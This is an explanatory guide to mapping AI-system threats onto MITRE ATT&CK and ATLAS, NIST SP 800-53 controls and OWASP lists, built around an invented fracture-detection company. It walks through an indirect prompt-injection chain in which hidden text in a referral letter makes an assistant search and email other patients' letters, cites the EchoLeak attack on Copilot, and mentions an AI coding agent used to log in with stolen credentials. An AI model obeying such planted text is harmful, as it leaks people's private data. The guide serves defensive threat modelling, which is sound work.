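# Classifying Threats to AI Systems with MITRE ATT&amp;CK, NIST SP 800-53 and OWASP Guidance

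## What ATT&amp;CK, SP 800-53 and the OWASP lists each classify

In threat classification, a team writes down how someone could attack a system, gives each attack a standard name, and links it to a flaw in the system and a safeguard against it. For AI systems, teams commonly take the names from three sources. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of how attackers behave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of security risks for several kinds of application, including language-model applications and AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools.

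Several published approaches combine the three, but no standards body has fixed how to do it. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links MITRE's attack techniques to SP 800-53 controls. It was written at MITRE and is not presented as a government position. In its AI Exchange guide, OWASP advises teams to apply SP 800-53 or a comparable control set to the complete AI system, then adapt it and add new controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025) is a project to adjust the control catalogue itself for AI. Some teams start from one of these, and others draw up their own mapping.

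### Threat, weakness, vulnerability, control and risk

People use these words loosely, and a threat table that does so soon lists the same thing in two columns. An invented company, for example, sells software that finds fractures in X-ray images. Its main asset is a model file containing a few gigabytes of parameters, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who has the file can run the product without paying for the years of data collection behind it. The company keeps the file in cloud storage, where every employee's account can read it and logging in requires only a password. An outsider buys one employee's password, logs in and copies the file.

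The threat is a possible event, in this case a theft that someone wants to happen. It exists even if the company has made no mistakes. A threat need not involve malice. Kressel and colleagues also count accidents, and an employee who posts the file in a public folder does much the same damage as a thief. A weakness is a general kind of flaw, in this case relying on a password alone to protect something valuable, and it occurs in thousands of unrelated systems. A vulnerability is that flaw in a specific place where somebody can exploit it, in this case the storage folder with its particular account settings. A control is a safeguard, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or allowing only the service that loads the model to read the file.

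*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy also known as AI 100-2, defines risk as a measure that combines the extent to which an event threatens a system with the severity of the outcome if it occurs. The open storage folder is the same vulnerability whether it holds the company's only product or a student's homework, but the risk is much greater if it holds the product. Some risk usually remains after controls are in place. For example, an attacker might get past a second login step by talking an employee into approving a false login request. Kressel and colleagues call this residual risk, which the organisation must accept, transfer, ignore or manage by other means such as insurance.

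### One entry from each source

ATT&CK sorts attackers' behaviour by purpose. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is what a particular attacker actually did. Logging in with the bought password falls under the technique *Valid Accounts* (MITRE, 2017). Its page gives a description, an identifier (T1078), the platforms on which the technique works, and four sub-techniques (T1078.001 to T1078.004) for default, domain, local and cloud accounts. Most of the page is procedure examples, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power network and a recent intrusion in which the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, log in to Mexican government systems with stolen credentials. The page also lists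 eight mitigations, such as multi-factor authentication (M1032), and a detection strategy with five analytics, which look for signs like logins at odd hours or from two distant places in quick succession.

Copying the file is a separate step that falls under another technique, T1530, which covers data taken from cloud storage, so even this simple theft needs two ATT&CK entries.

Each ATT&CK entry records behaviour that attackers are known to use, but that behaviour may also be ordinary. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that prints a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are, but technicians also run it all day, so an alert on every use would be excessive. Strom and colleagues therefore reject using ATT&CK as a checklist. They refer readers who want a list of software flaws to other MITRE projects, CWE and CAPEC.

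The catalogue also keeps changing. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part for company networks and cloud systems now has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics. MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in the April edition of *Updates* (2026), but the description of T1078 still uses the old name. A team that copies identifiers into a table should also copy the version number.

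An SP 800-53 entry is an instruction to the defender and does not describe an attacker. AC-6, Least Privilege, is a typical entry. "AC" stands for the Access Control family, one of 20 in the current revision, and 6 is the control's number within the family. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, shows the parts of the entry. The control statement requires the organisation to allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access their assigned tasks need. A discussion explains how to read the requirement. Labels show that AC-6 belongs to the moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems whose failure would do moderate or high harm.

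Many controls also have enhancements, numbered in brackets, which add to the base control and depend on it. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of threats to spacecraft, reprints this numbering, with AC-2 as Account Management and AC-2(3) as the enhancement for disabling accounts. At the fracture company, applying AC-6 would stop a data scientist's login from opening the production model, and applying AC-2(3) would disable the accounts of people who have left.

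OWASP writes its entries for developers. The 2025 list for language-model applications opens with LLM01:2025, Prompt Injection, where "01" is the rank and "2025" is the edition. An entry's rank can change between editions, so the number is of little use without the year. Each entry describes the problem and its common forms, gives advice on prevention and includes a few example attack scenarios. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, praise the list as clear and practical but find little in it about what an attacker must be able to do, since OWASP did not set out to categorise tactics and techniques. OWASP describes the list as intentionally incomplete.

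These entries are only loosely weaknesses. "Prompt injection", for example, names an attack. The underlying weakness is that a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The lists work well enough as catalogues of weaknesses if the team records the underlying flaw as well as the title.

### Why teams combine them, and why the entries do not line up

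ATT&CK classifies what attackers do, SP 800-53 classifies safeguards, and the OWASP lists classify, roughly, what is wrong with the application. A team with only SP 800-53 has hundreds of controls but can't tell which ones apply to the theft of a model file. ATT&CK describes the attack, but its mitigations are brief and are not what a US federal auditor will assess. Neither has much on the design faults specific to language-model applications, which the OWASP lists cover.

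Attack techniques do not match weaknesses and controls one to one. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense built a crosswalk, a table linking the entries of one framework to those of another, because SP 800-53 had no connection to attacker techniques. The center's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings* has more than 6,300 links. Its *T1078 Valid Accounts Mappings* links that technique to 25 controls, from account management to supplier reviews. The center's *NIST 800-53 AC-6*, based on an older version of ATT&CK, links least privilege to about 200 techniques and sub-techniques, including password guessing and disk wiping. The number is high because least privilege helps against nearly anything an intruder does with somebody else's account.

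The SP 800-53 links don't show how effective each control is against a technique. Every SP 800-53 control on the T1078 page is labelled "Protects", whether it would stop the intruder's login or only make it slightly less likely. The page also maps Microsoft 365 features and grades some of them. Role-based access control, for example, is rated "Minimal" against T1078 because it limits what the intruder can do after logging in but doesn't prevent the login. A team that measures "coverage" by counting SP 800-53 links gives supplier reviews the same weight as multi-factor login.

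*NIST 800-53 MAPPING SCOPE*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, also deliberately limits the crosswalk to base controls, without their enhancements, in 11 of the 20 control families. It excludes Audit and Accountability because logs detect an attack but do not mitigate it. It also excludes Incident Response, Awareness and Training, and physical protection. That rule is defensible for a crosswalk of mitigations. But a record of file downloads may be the only evidence of the theft that the fracture company ever gets, and a team that took its controls from the crosswalk alone would have no audit control.

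### Why ATLAS sits beside ATT&CK

A rival of the fracture company could get something close to the stolen file without stealing a password or breaking into anything. It could sign up as a paying customer, submit a few hundred thousand X-rays through the ordinary interface, record the answers and train its own model to reproduce them. Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as concerned with how outsiders compromise computer networks and operate inside them. This attack does not fit that description, because the rival never enters the company's network.

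MITRE created a companion catalogue, ATLAS, for such cases because traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. ATLAS has the same structure of tactics and techniques as ATT&CK, and its identifiers begin with "AML". In the version that Kiribuchi and colleagues used, the rival's method is AML.T0024.002, Extract ML Model. Kressel and colleagues are also concerned that assessors who learned their criteria on conventional systems may fail to look for AI-specific threats.

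A threat table for an AI system usually needs both MITRE catalogues, ATLAS and ATT&CK, because an AI system is still a computer system with accounts, servers and storage. Vassilev and colleagues make the same division, restricting their taxonomy to attacks on machine learning and leaving attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional taxonomies.

The boundary between them can change. MITRE added both AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026. In an AI-enabled technique, the attacker uses AI, as in the Mexican case, and the victim may not own any AI system. Such techniques can make an attack on the fracture company cheaper, but they are not a separate class of threat to its model.

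### From data collection to monitoring

Attacks on machine learning are easier to place if you know how a model is produced. A team collects data, cleans it and, for many tasks, labels it; for the fracture model, radiologists mark which images show a break. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its answers fit the labels. Often the team fine-tunes a model that someone else trained, and so inherits whatever is in it. The team then evaluates the model on data held back from training, stores the model file, and deploys it in an application where users or other programs send it inputs. After deployment, the team monitors inputs, outputs and error rates, and retrains the model when performance drops.

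Published lifecycles divide this process into different stages. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-stage scheme from the AI Vulnerability Database, an open collection of flaws in AI systems. The scheme runs from business understanding to deployment and has no monitoring stage. This omission matters for threat work because, in the architecture that Kiribuchi and colleagues assume, data from live operation is used for periodic fine-tuning, so someone with only a customer account may be able to influence the next version of the model.

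OWASP sorts threats by whether the attacker reaches the system during development, through ordinary use of the model, or by attacking the running system. Its guide therefore lists model theft three times, as a leak of the parameters from the development environment, as theft through queries, and as direct theft from the system in production. The owner suffers the same loss in each case, but the controls are mostly different.

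The table gives the main attacks on machine learning, with identifiers from the index in Vassilev and colleagues. The examples are invented.

| Attack | NIST identifier | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer | A claimant changes a few pixels in an X-ray, and the model reports a fracture that is not there. |
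| Poisoning | NISTAML.013 (data), NISTAML.026 (model) | Tampers with the training data or with the model's parameters | Someone uploads wrongly labelled scans to a public collection on which the company trains. |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Queries a model to learn its design or parameters, or to build a copy | A rival submits images as a customer and trains its own model on the answers. |
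| Privacy attacks on training data | NISTAML.032 to NISTAML.034 | Infers facts about the training data from the model's outputs | An insurer works out from the model's unusual confidence that one patient's scan was in the training set. |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 (direct), NISTAML.015 (indirect) | Gives a language model text that overrides its intended instructions | Hidden text in a referral letter makes a clinic's AI assistant forward other patients' letters. |

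The top two rows, poisoning and evasion, differ in timing. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. As an example of evasion, Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that vision models mistook for speed limit signs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker acts at both stages, first planting a pattern in the training images, such as a small mark in one corner, and later adding the same mark to an input to trigger the wrong answer. This requires more access than plain evasion, which matters when a team estimates how likely each attack is.

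Vassilev and colleagues file model extraction under privacy, because researchers in this field use that word for keeping the model secret as well as for protecting the people in its data. A threat table is more useful if it lists extraction separately from the other privacy attacks. Extraction harms the company, which loses its product, while the others harm patients, and different laws apply. Direct and indirect prompt injection are also worth separating. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model. In the indirect form, as with the referral letter, the attacker leaves text where the model will read it and may never touch the system.

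Names match across the AI catalogues no better than techniques match controls. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their prompt injection category to six entries in the NIST index and four in ATLAS. They also found model poisoning under three NIST identifiers, one each for attacks on availability, attacks on integrity and attacks through the supply chain. Since June 2025, the official record for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so even accurately copied identifiers need checking against the correction.

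## Choosing a framework and dividing the system into parts

Because the catalogues' categories do not match, a team needs its own list to attach their entries to, and must first decide how to organize it. The headings could be the parts of the system, the stages at which an attacker can reach it, the things an attacker might want, or the kinds of loss. The choice matters mainly for threats nobody has thought of yet, because people notice an empty heading more easily than a missing one. For example, listing the system's parts will show that nobody has considered the backup copies, and listing attackers' aims will show that nobody has considered sabotage.

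Suppose the fracture company adds an assistant built on a language model that another firm runs. The assistant reads a referral letter, searches a store of earlier letters and clinical guidelines, drafts a report and emails it to the referring doctor. Someone sends in a letter with hidden text that makes the assistant email other patients' letters to a stranger. Four published frameworks would each classify this event differently.

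### Four ways to file one event

In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues sort by part of the system. They name four elements:

- The environment is the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage.
- The AI platform is the application software, the AI software and the operating system.
- The AI model is the program that turns inputs into outputs.
- AI data is the data on which developers train and tune the model.

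Kressel and colleagues present the four elements as a complete set, so a team must address every risk in at least one of them. They list controls separately for each element because the same control can require different questions for different elements. Under SR-3, a supply chain control, an assessor asks how the environment keeps out unvetted open-source models. For the model, the assessor asks how the organisation tracks the model's chain of custody.

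SAFE-AI links ATLAS to SP 800-53 and marks the techniques that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK, but it cites nothing from OWASP. It is mainly for people who write and assess security plans, especially in US federal agencies. It leaves out fairness, explainability and reliability because it treats them as outside security. Its definition of AI data is a bigger problem for the assistant, because it covers training and tuning data but not the referral letter, the assistant's instructions or the store of old letters. One team might classify the store as part of the environment because it is storage, and another as part of the platform because the application searches it. The two teams would then look up different controls.

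The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the current edition of OWASP's guide, sorts threats by stage and route under OWASP's three headings (development, input and the running system). It crosses these with six impacts, grouped under three attacker goals: disclose, deceive and disrupt. The hidden text is an input threat whose impact is a loss of confidentiality for "augmentation data", the guide's term for whatever the application adds to the model's input during use, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents and an agent's memory. The 2025 edition named only input data at this point, so the current edition suits the assistant better.

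Some attacks involve more than one stage. Backdoor poisoning is both a development-time attack and an input attack, and a team that classifies it as only one may defend against it only at that stage.

The AI Exchange has the widest audience of the four, from engineers and testers to privacy staff, and covers rule-based systems as well as machine learning. It deliberately leaves out attacks on conventional assets, so a team that relies on it alone has only part of a threat list. *Runtime conventional security threats*, for example, refers readers elsewhere for threats such as a break-in to an application's user database. The Exchange's links to the three sources are uneven. It matches its notes on generative AI to entries in OWASP's language-model list, but mentions SP 800-53 only as one of several places to find conventional controls. Its roadmap includes a mapping to NIST's frameworks and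 ATLAS.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) classifies threats first by the attacker's objective. It borrows the layered structure of ATT&CK and lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Twenty-five of the subtechniques are kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech and unauthorised medical advice, because the framework covers what a model produces as well as how people attack it. The hidden text is Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2), under the objective Goal Hijacking, but the theft of the letters also fits Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3), under Data Privacy Violations.

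Chang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They list each technique under one objective but accept that many techniques serve several. Detection Evasion, for instance, is listed under Supply Chain Compromise even though they say it helps with nearly every other objective. A team should take identifiers from the report's appendix or from Cisco's website, because the body of the report does not always match them. For example, OB-002 refers to data theft in one passage of the body but to Jailbreak in the appendix.

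The website for Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* describes mappings to NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, ATLAS and the OWASP lists for language models and agents, but not to SP 800-53. Chang and colleagues leave most of the mapping to controls for later releases. The framework is therefore most useful to red teams, who attack a system with permission to test it. Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with others on seven dimensions. They give their own a "Yes" on all seven, and no other framework gets more than one. The dimensions are largely the features they set out to build, so the comparison describes their aims fairly but is poor evidence of quality.

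Huwyler's (2025) *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* is meant to help engineers communicate with the people who set budgets. The taxonomy has nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and IP (intellectual property) threat. Huwyler links them to five kinds of business loss (confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation) so that a company can use them to simulate its financial losses. Privacy threats, for example, lead mainly to confidentiality losses and legal losses such as fines. The hidden text would go under misuse, where Huwyler puts prompt injection, though a compliance officer might well choose privacy.

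Huwyler aligns the domains with the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide) and ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI systems). The paper compares its coverage with that of ATLAS and the OWASP language-model list but does not link them entry by entry, and it does not use SP 800-53. The main advantage of the domains is that they cover failures without an attacker, such as drift, where a model gets worse because the world has changed since training.

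### Two more candidates

None of these four links MITRE's techniques, SP 800-53 controls and the OWASP lists together. Two other frameworks looked as if they might.

Version 2.0 of the AI Security Framework from Databricks, a data and AI platform company, divides a generic AI system into 12 components, from raw data and data preparation to model serving and platform security, and lists 62 risks across them (Databricks, 2025). Databricks then added agents as a thirteenth component, for a total of 97 risks and 73 controls (Databricks, 2026). According to *Agentic AI Security* (Veuve, Khawaja et al.), the new risks concern agents' memory, planning and use of tools.

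Databricks also publishes a spreadsheet that maps the risks and controls to ATLAS, ATT&CK, the OWASP lists for language models and machine learning, and "NIST". The spreadsheet's introduction does not specify which NIST publication, so a team that needs SP 800-53 identifiers should check the NIST entries before relying on them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, maps its AI Controls Matrix of 247 control objectives to five frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's AI risk framework, but not to ATT&CK, SP 800-53 or OWASP guidance (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Bregkou mentions SP 800-53 only to say that NIST's AI guidance leaves infrastructure security to it. The matrix is useful for dividing responsibility with suppliers, but it does not belong in the comparison below.

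| Framework | Sorts threats by | Links to | Mainly serves | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues | Part of the system (4 elements) | ATLAS, some ATT&CK, SP 800-53 | People who write and assess security plans | OWASP lists; prompts and retrieved data |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Stage and route of attack | OWASP language-model list; SP 800-53 only in general terms | Security, privacy and engineering staff | Attacks on conventional assets |
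| Cisco, Chang and colleagues | Attacker's objective | ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2, OWASP lists for language models and agents | Red teams | SP 800-53 |
| Huwyler | Kind of failure, tied to loss | NIST AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001, EU AI Act | Risk, legal and audit staff | Entry-level links to ATLAS or OWASP; SP 800-53 |
| Databricks | Part of the system (13 components) | ATLAS, ATT&CK, OWASP lists, an unspecified NIST publication | Data and security teams, especially its customers | Setup instructions for other platforms |

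Sorting by part of the system is the best choice for a table that must assign SP 800-53 controls to threats, because each part has an owner and each control has to be installed on a particular part. SAFE-AI is the closest starting point if the team widens "AI data" to include everything the model reads while in use and adds a column for OWASP entries. The other schemes can supply further columns, so that a tester can filter the table by Cisco objective and a finance director by Huwyler's kinds of loss.

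### What the incident test measured

Huwyler is the only one of the four to report a test on real cases. Huwyler found a domain for each of the 133 incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%). The other six domains together accounted for the remaining 9.

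The paper is inconsistent about these results. Its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but its results section attributes the low count for biases to under-reporting. The detailed counts are probably the ones to use, but a careful reader would want the list of incidents.

Even if the counts are right, classifying every incident is easy when the categories are broad. A taxonomy with a single category for all incidents would also score 100%. Misuse comes close to being that broad, since it includes prompt injection, deepfakes and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. The fracture company would deal with prompt injection by limiting what its assistant can do, and with unapproved tools by changing staff policy. It could do little about a stranger's deepfake. Classifying an incident as misuse therefore gives the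 company almost no guidance on what to do next. Huwyler also used the same database to rank the sub-threats within each domain, so the test was not fully independent of the taxonomy.

A better test would give two people the same incident reports and the same definitions, keep them apart, and count how often they choose the same category. Huwyler reports no second classifier. The raw rate of agreement would not be enough, because two people who both favour "misuse" will often agree by luck. If each assigned labels at random in Huwyler's proportions, they would agree on about 0.61² + 0.27² + 0.05², or roughly 45%, of incidents. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for luck:

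kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agreed on 80% of incidents, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but much weaker agreement than the 80% figure suggests.

The test should pair an engineer with a lawyer, since Huwyler wants the taxonomy to give those professions a common language. It should cover the 53 sub-threats as well as the nine domains. Some disagreements are easy to predict. The taxonomy lists extraction attacks under adversarial threats and model extraction again under IP threats. The same downloaded file could also be both a tainted open-source model, which belongs to poisoning, and a compromised pre-trained model, which belongs to supply chain.

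The team also needs to know whether incidents with the same label call for similar controls, because two people can agree on a label that doesn't help them choose a control. No framework in the table comes with published evidence of that kind, so a team can run a small test itself. Two colleagues classify the same 20 threats separately, and the team rewrites its definitions wherever the two disagree before it fills in the rest of the table.

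### Listing the components

Whether a framework has four elements or 13, the team needs to list the actual parts of its system under those headings. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing the items involved at each step, and naming an owner or supplier for each item.

For the assistant, the team would follow one referral letter from arrival to the outgoing email and list everything that reads it, adds to it or acts on it. The team would then work backwards from each model file to the data and software that produced it, because a diagram of the running system would not show an attack during training. The list might begin with the following invented entries.

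| Component | What to record | Example entry | Owner | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Source, sensitivity, who can change them | Labelled X-rays for the fracture model | Head of data | Company |
| Weights | Version, origin, data used in training | Language model behind the assistant | Product manager | Model supplier |
| Prompts | Text, version, who can edit it | Standing instructions for drafting reports | Product manager | Company |
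| Retrieval stores | Source documents, search index, access rules | Earlier referral letters and guidelines | Clinical records lead | Cloud supplier |
| Tools | What each can read, change or send | Function that emails reports | Lead developer | Company |
| Credentials | What each one opens, who holds it, expiry date | Key for the supplier's model service | Security lead | Company |
| Hosting | Servers, locations, logs, backups | Supplier's servers and prompt logs | Operations lead | Model supplier |

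The owner is a named person inside the company who is responsible for the component, even if someone else runs it. "The AI team" is not an owner, because no single person would be responsible for noticing problems such as an expired key.

How finely to divide the system is a matter of judgement, but a practical rule is to split an entry when its parts have different owners or when different people can write to them. By that rule, the retrieval store probably needs two entries, one for the source letters, which outsiders write, and one for the search index, which only the company's software writes. The assistant's instructions and the letters it reads also need separate entries, even though both reach the model as text.

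The sensitivity of a weights file depends on the data used to train the model. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organisation must assume that the information is now part of the model. If the company tuned a model on patients' letters, it would have to protect the new file as it protects the letters, and a developer could no longer copy it to an open test server. A model that only processes the letters, without changing, does not become sensitive in this way. The inventory can show the difference only if it records which data went into each version.

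Versions also matter for testing. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a change to a prompt, retrieval source or tool can invalidate earlier test results, and advises teams to version these parts together and retest after a change. If a test report names the model but not the prompt, readers can't tell from it whether the prompt has changed since the test.

### When a supplier runs the model

The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes three arrangements for using a model. When a company uses a hosted model, the supplier secures the model and its servers, but the company must still secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. A company that downloads and runs a model must also check the file, isolate the model and patch the software around it. A company that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data, the pipeline and the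 decision to release the model. Tuning a hosted model falls between these arrangements, and both the company and the supplier have duties.

Products often mix these arrangements. The fracture company trained its own image model but rents the language model, so labeling the whole product "supplier-hosted" would be wrong for the image model. The Exchange therefore advises recording who is responsible for each component.

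Individual controls can also have two owners. In US federal practice, a system can inherit a "common control" that the wider organisation provides. Kressel and colleagues point out that controls on AI services are typically hybrid, with the supplier carrying out one part and the customer another, and that the security plan must state who does which part. For least privilege (AC-6), the supplier decides which of its employees can read the assistant's stored prompts, and the fracture company decides which of its programs can use the key to the service. A plan that assigns AC-6 only to the supplier leaves nobody responsible for restricting use of the key.

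The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* gives every control an ownership attribute. Version 1.1 has separate guidance for five roles, which Bregkou lists as model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider. A company can hold more than one role. The fracture company is an AI customer of the language-model firm and an application provider to its clinics, which will have their own questions about the assistant.

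The company needs evidence that the supplier is meeting its responsibilities, as well as a record of what they are. OWASP suggests asking how the supplier protects its interface, manages keys, keeps logs and retains data, and whether the model sends sensitive inputs to third parties. The company should record the answers in a responsibility matrix and can use audits to check them. If the supplier will not explain how it handles a risk, the company can accept the risk, add its own protections or choose another supplier. A small company has little power to make a large AI firm answer, so it will often have to add its own protections, for example by removing patients' names before a letter leaves its network.

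### What a missing component hides

Every later step works through the inventory line by line, so a component missing from it gets no attack techniques, weaknesses, controls or score. The finished table will still look complete, even if that component is vulnerable.

Suppose the fracture company leaves the retrieval store out of its table. It lists the language model, filters hidden text out of incoming letters and restricts the email function to addresses of known doctors. These controls all work, but the store contains letters from every clinic, and the program that searches it can read them all. OWASP warns that such a system will probably not respect the documents' original access rights. A doctor at one clinic asks the assistant about similar fractures and receives, at an approved address, a report with details of another clinic's patient. This happens without an attacker, and because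 the table has no row for the store, there was nowhere to record the need to check which clinic is asking.

Leaving a tool out of the inventory causes a different error, because it can make a serious threat look impossible. The OWASP AI Exchange explains that an agent can leak sensitive data only if three conditions hold: attacker-controlled text reaches the model, the model or a connected agent can read sensitive data, and one of them can send data out. An inventory that omits the email function shows the first two conditions but not the third. A reviewer who relied on it would reasonably conclude that the hidden text could at worst produce a bad draft.

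Credentials are an easy way to catch such omissions. Each key or account gives access to something, so the team can export the full list from its password vault and cloud accounts and check that each entry has a matching line in the inventory. For example, the assistant needs an account to send email, and that account will be on the list even if nobody remembered the function that uses it. The team can check supplier invoices in the same way to find hosted services. Neither check will find a document that someone pasted into a prompt by hand, so the team still has to read the prompts.

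## Matching threats to attack techniques

Once the inventory is complete, the team can describe how someone might attack each component, then look up the catalogue entry for each of the attacker's actions. The description should come first because a team that starts by browsing the ATT&CK matrix can easily pick a technique with a familiar title and then describe the threat to fit it.

### Writing the attack as steps

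"Someone steals patients' letters through the assistant" is too broad to have an identifier, because several different attacks could have that result. The team needs to write out one attack as a sequence of actions, naming who or what performs each one and which component it affects.

Suppose the attacker uses a stolen password to log in to a clinic's cloud email account, because the fracture company trusts that address, and sends a referral letter containing the hidden text. The assistant reads the letter and follows the hidden text, which makes it search the store of earlier letters and email what it finds to the attacker. If the team described all this as "the attacker tricks the assistant", it would probably record prompt injection and leave out the login, the search and the email.

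A numbered list is enough for an attack this short. For longer ones, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describes Attack Flow, a tool that turns evidence from an incident into a connected diagram.

The team then chooses a catalogue for each step. ATT&CK covers steps against accounts, servers, networks and ordinary storage, while ATLAS covers steps against the model, its data, its prompts or an agent's tools. To decide, the team can ask whether the step would still work if conventional software replaced the model. The stolen password would still open the mailbox, so that step belongs in ATT&CK. An instruction written in a letter belongs in ATLAS because a conventional filing program would not follow it.

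The ATLAS data file from MITRE (2026) includes an exercise in which Microsoft's red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. The team found a valid account, crafted inputs to fool a model, and then took data out. The first and last steps are ordinary ATT&CK techniques, but classifying the second requires ATLAS.

Next, the team reads the full description of each candidate entry and picks the most specific one that the evidence supports. If nobody knew what kind of account the password was for, the team would choose T1078 rather than its sub-technique for cloud accounts. If nothing fits, the team should leave the identifier blank and explain why, since some attacks on machine learning have no ATLAS entry. The finished rows might look like this, with invented evidence.

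| Step | Catalogue | Technique | Tactic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker logs in to a clinic's email | ATT&CK v20.1 | T1078.004, Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts | Initial Access | The clinic confirms that it has no second login step. Nobody has tested it. |
| Assistant follows hidden text in a letter | ATLAS 2026.07 | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution | The assistant obeyed a test letter in 4 of 10 trials. |
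| Assistant searches earlier letters | ATLAS 2026.07 | AML.T0085.000, Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Collection | Settings show that the search account can read every clinic's letters. |
| Assistant emails letters to the attacker | ATLAS 2026.07 | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration | The assistant sent a dummy letter to an outside address in a test. |

"RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application fetches documents and adds them to the model's input.

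The evidence column should show why the step is possible on this system and why the team chose this entry over similar ones. A log of a real attempt is stronger evidence than a test, which is stronger than a reading of the design. For the last row, the team might add that it considered AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, but chose AML.T0086 because it specifically covers sending data out through a tool. Without that note, the next reviewer will raise the same question again.

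Published cases can support a match if the team compares them with the attack step by step. The closest case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security's researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot. They sent a user an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, it searched the data the user could read and put sensitive information into its response. The information then left in requests to web addresses the attacker controlled, and the user never had to open the email. EchoLeak supports the second and third rows of the table well, but the fourth less well because the data did not leave through an email tool.

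### What the ATLAS data file contains

The 2026.07 edition of the ATLAS file has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and more than 60 case studies. Its mitigations are numbered up to AML.M0036. In September 2025, ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's release notes. Much of the new material concerns agents and language models. The sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, covers attackers moving from one part of an AI environment to another.

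Fourteen of the 16 tactics link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI:

- AI Model Access covers getting any level of access to a model, from using a product that contains it to knowing its internals.
- AI Attack Staging covers preparation such as training a stand-in model or crafting inputs to fool the real one. The rival who trains a copy of the fracture model would do much of this on its own computers, where the fracture company can't see it.

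Links between individual techniques are less complete. The ATLAS entry AML.T0000, Search Open Technical Databases, and its sub-techniques for preprints and technical blogs link to ATT&CK's T1596, but its sub-technique for journals has no link. ATT&CK may therefore have a counterpart even where a link is missing. Linked entries can also differ, as AML.T0000 is about finding out how the victim uses AI. Where both catalogues describe the same ordinary step, the team can use the ATT&CK identifier and note the ATLAS one in the same row to avoid counting the step twice.

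Each technique also has a platform field, with values that include Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. Filtering by this field is a quick first step. The fracture model is predictive, while the assistant is both generative and agentic.

The maturity field, which MITRE added in September 2025, records the strongest evidence that a technique works:

- Feasible means that researchers have shown it to work in a research or academic setting.
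- Demonstrated means that it worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that an attacker used it in a real incident.

A sub-technique can be less mature than its parent. AML.T0002, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, is rated Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is rated only Demonstrated. A team that copies the parent's rating into a row about datasets would overstate the evidence.

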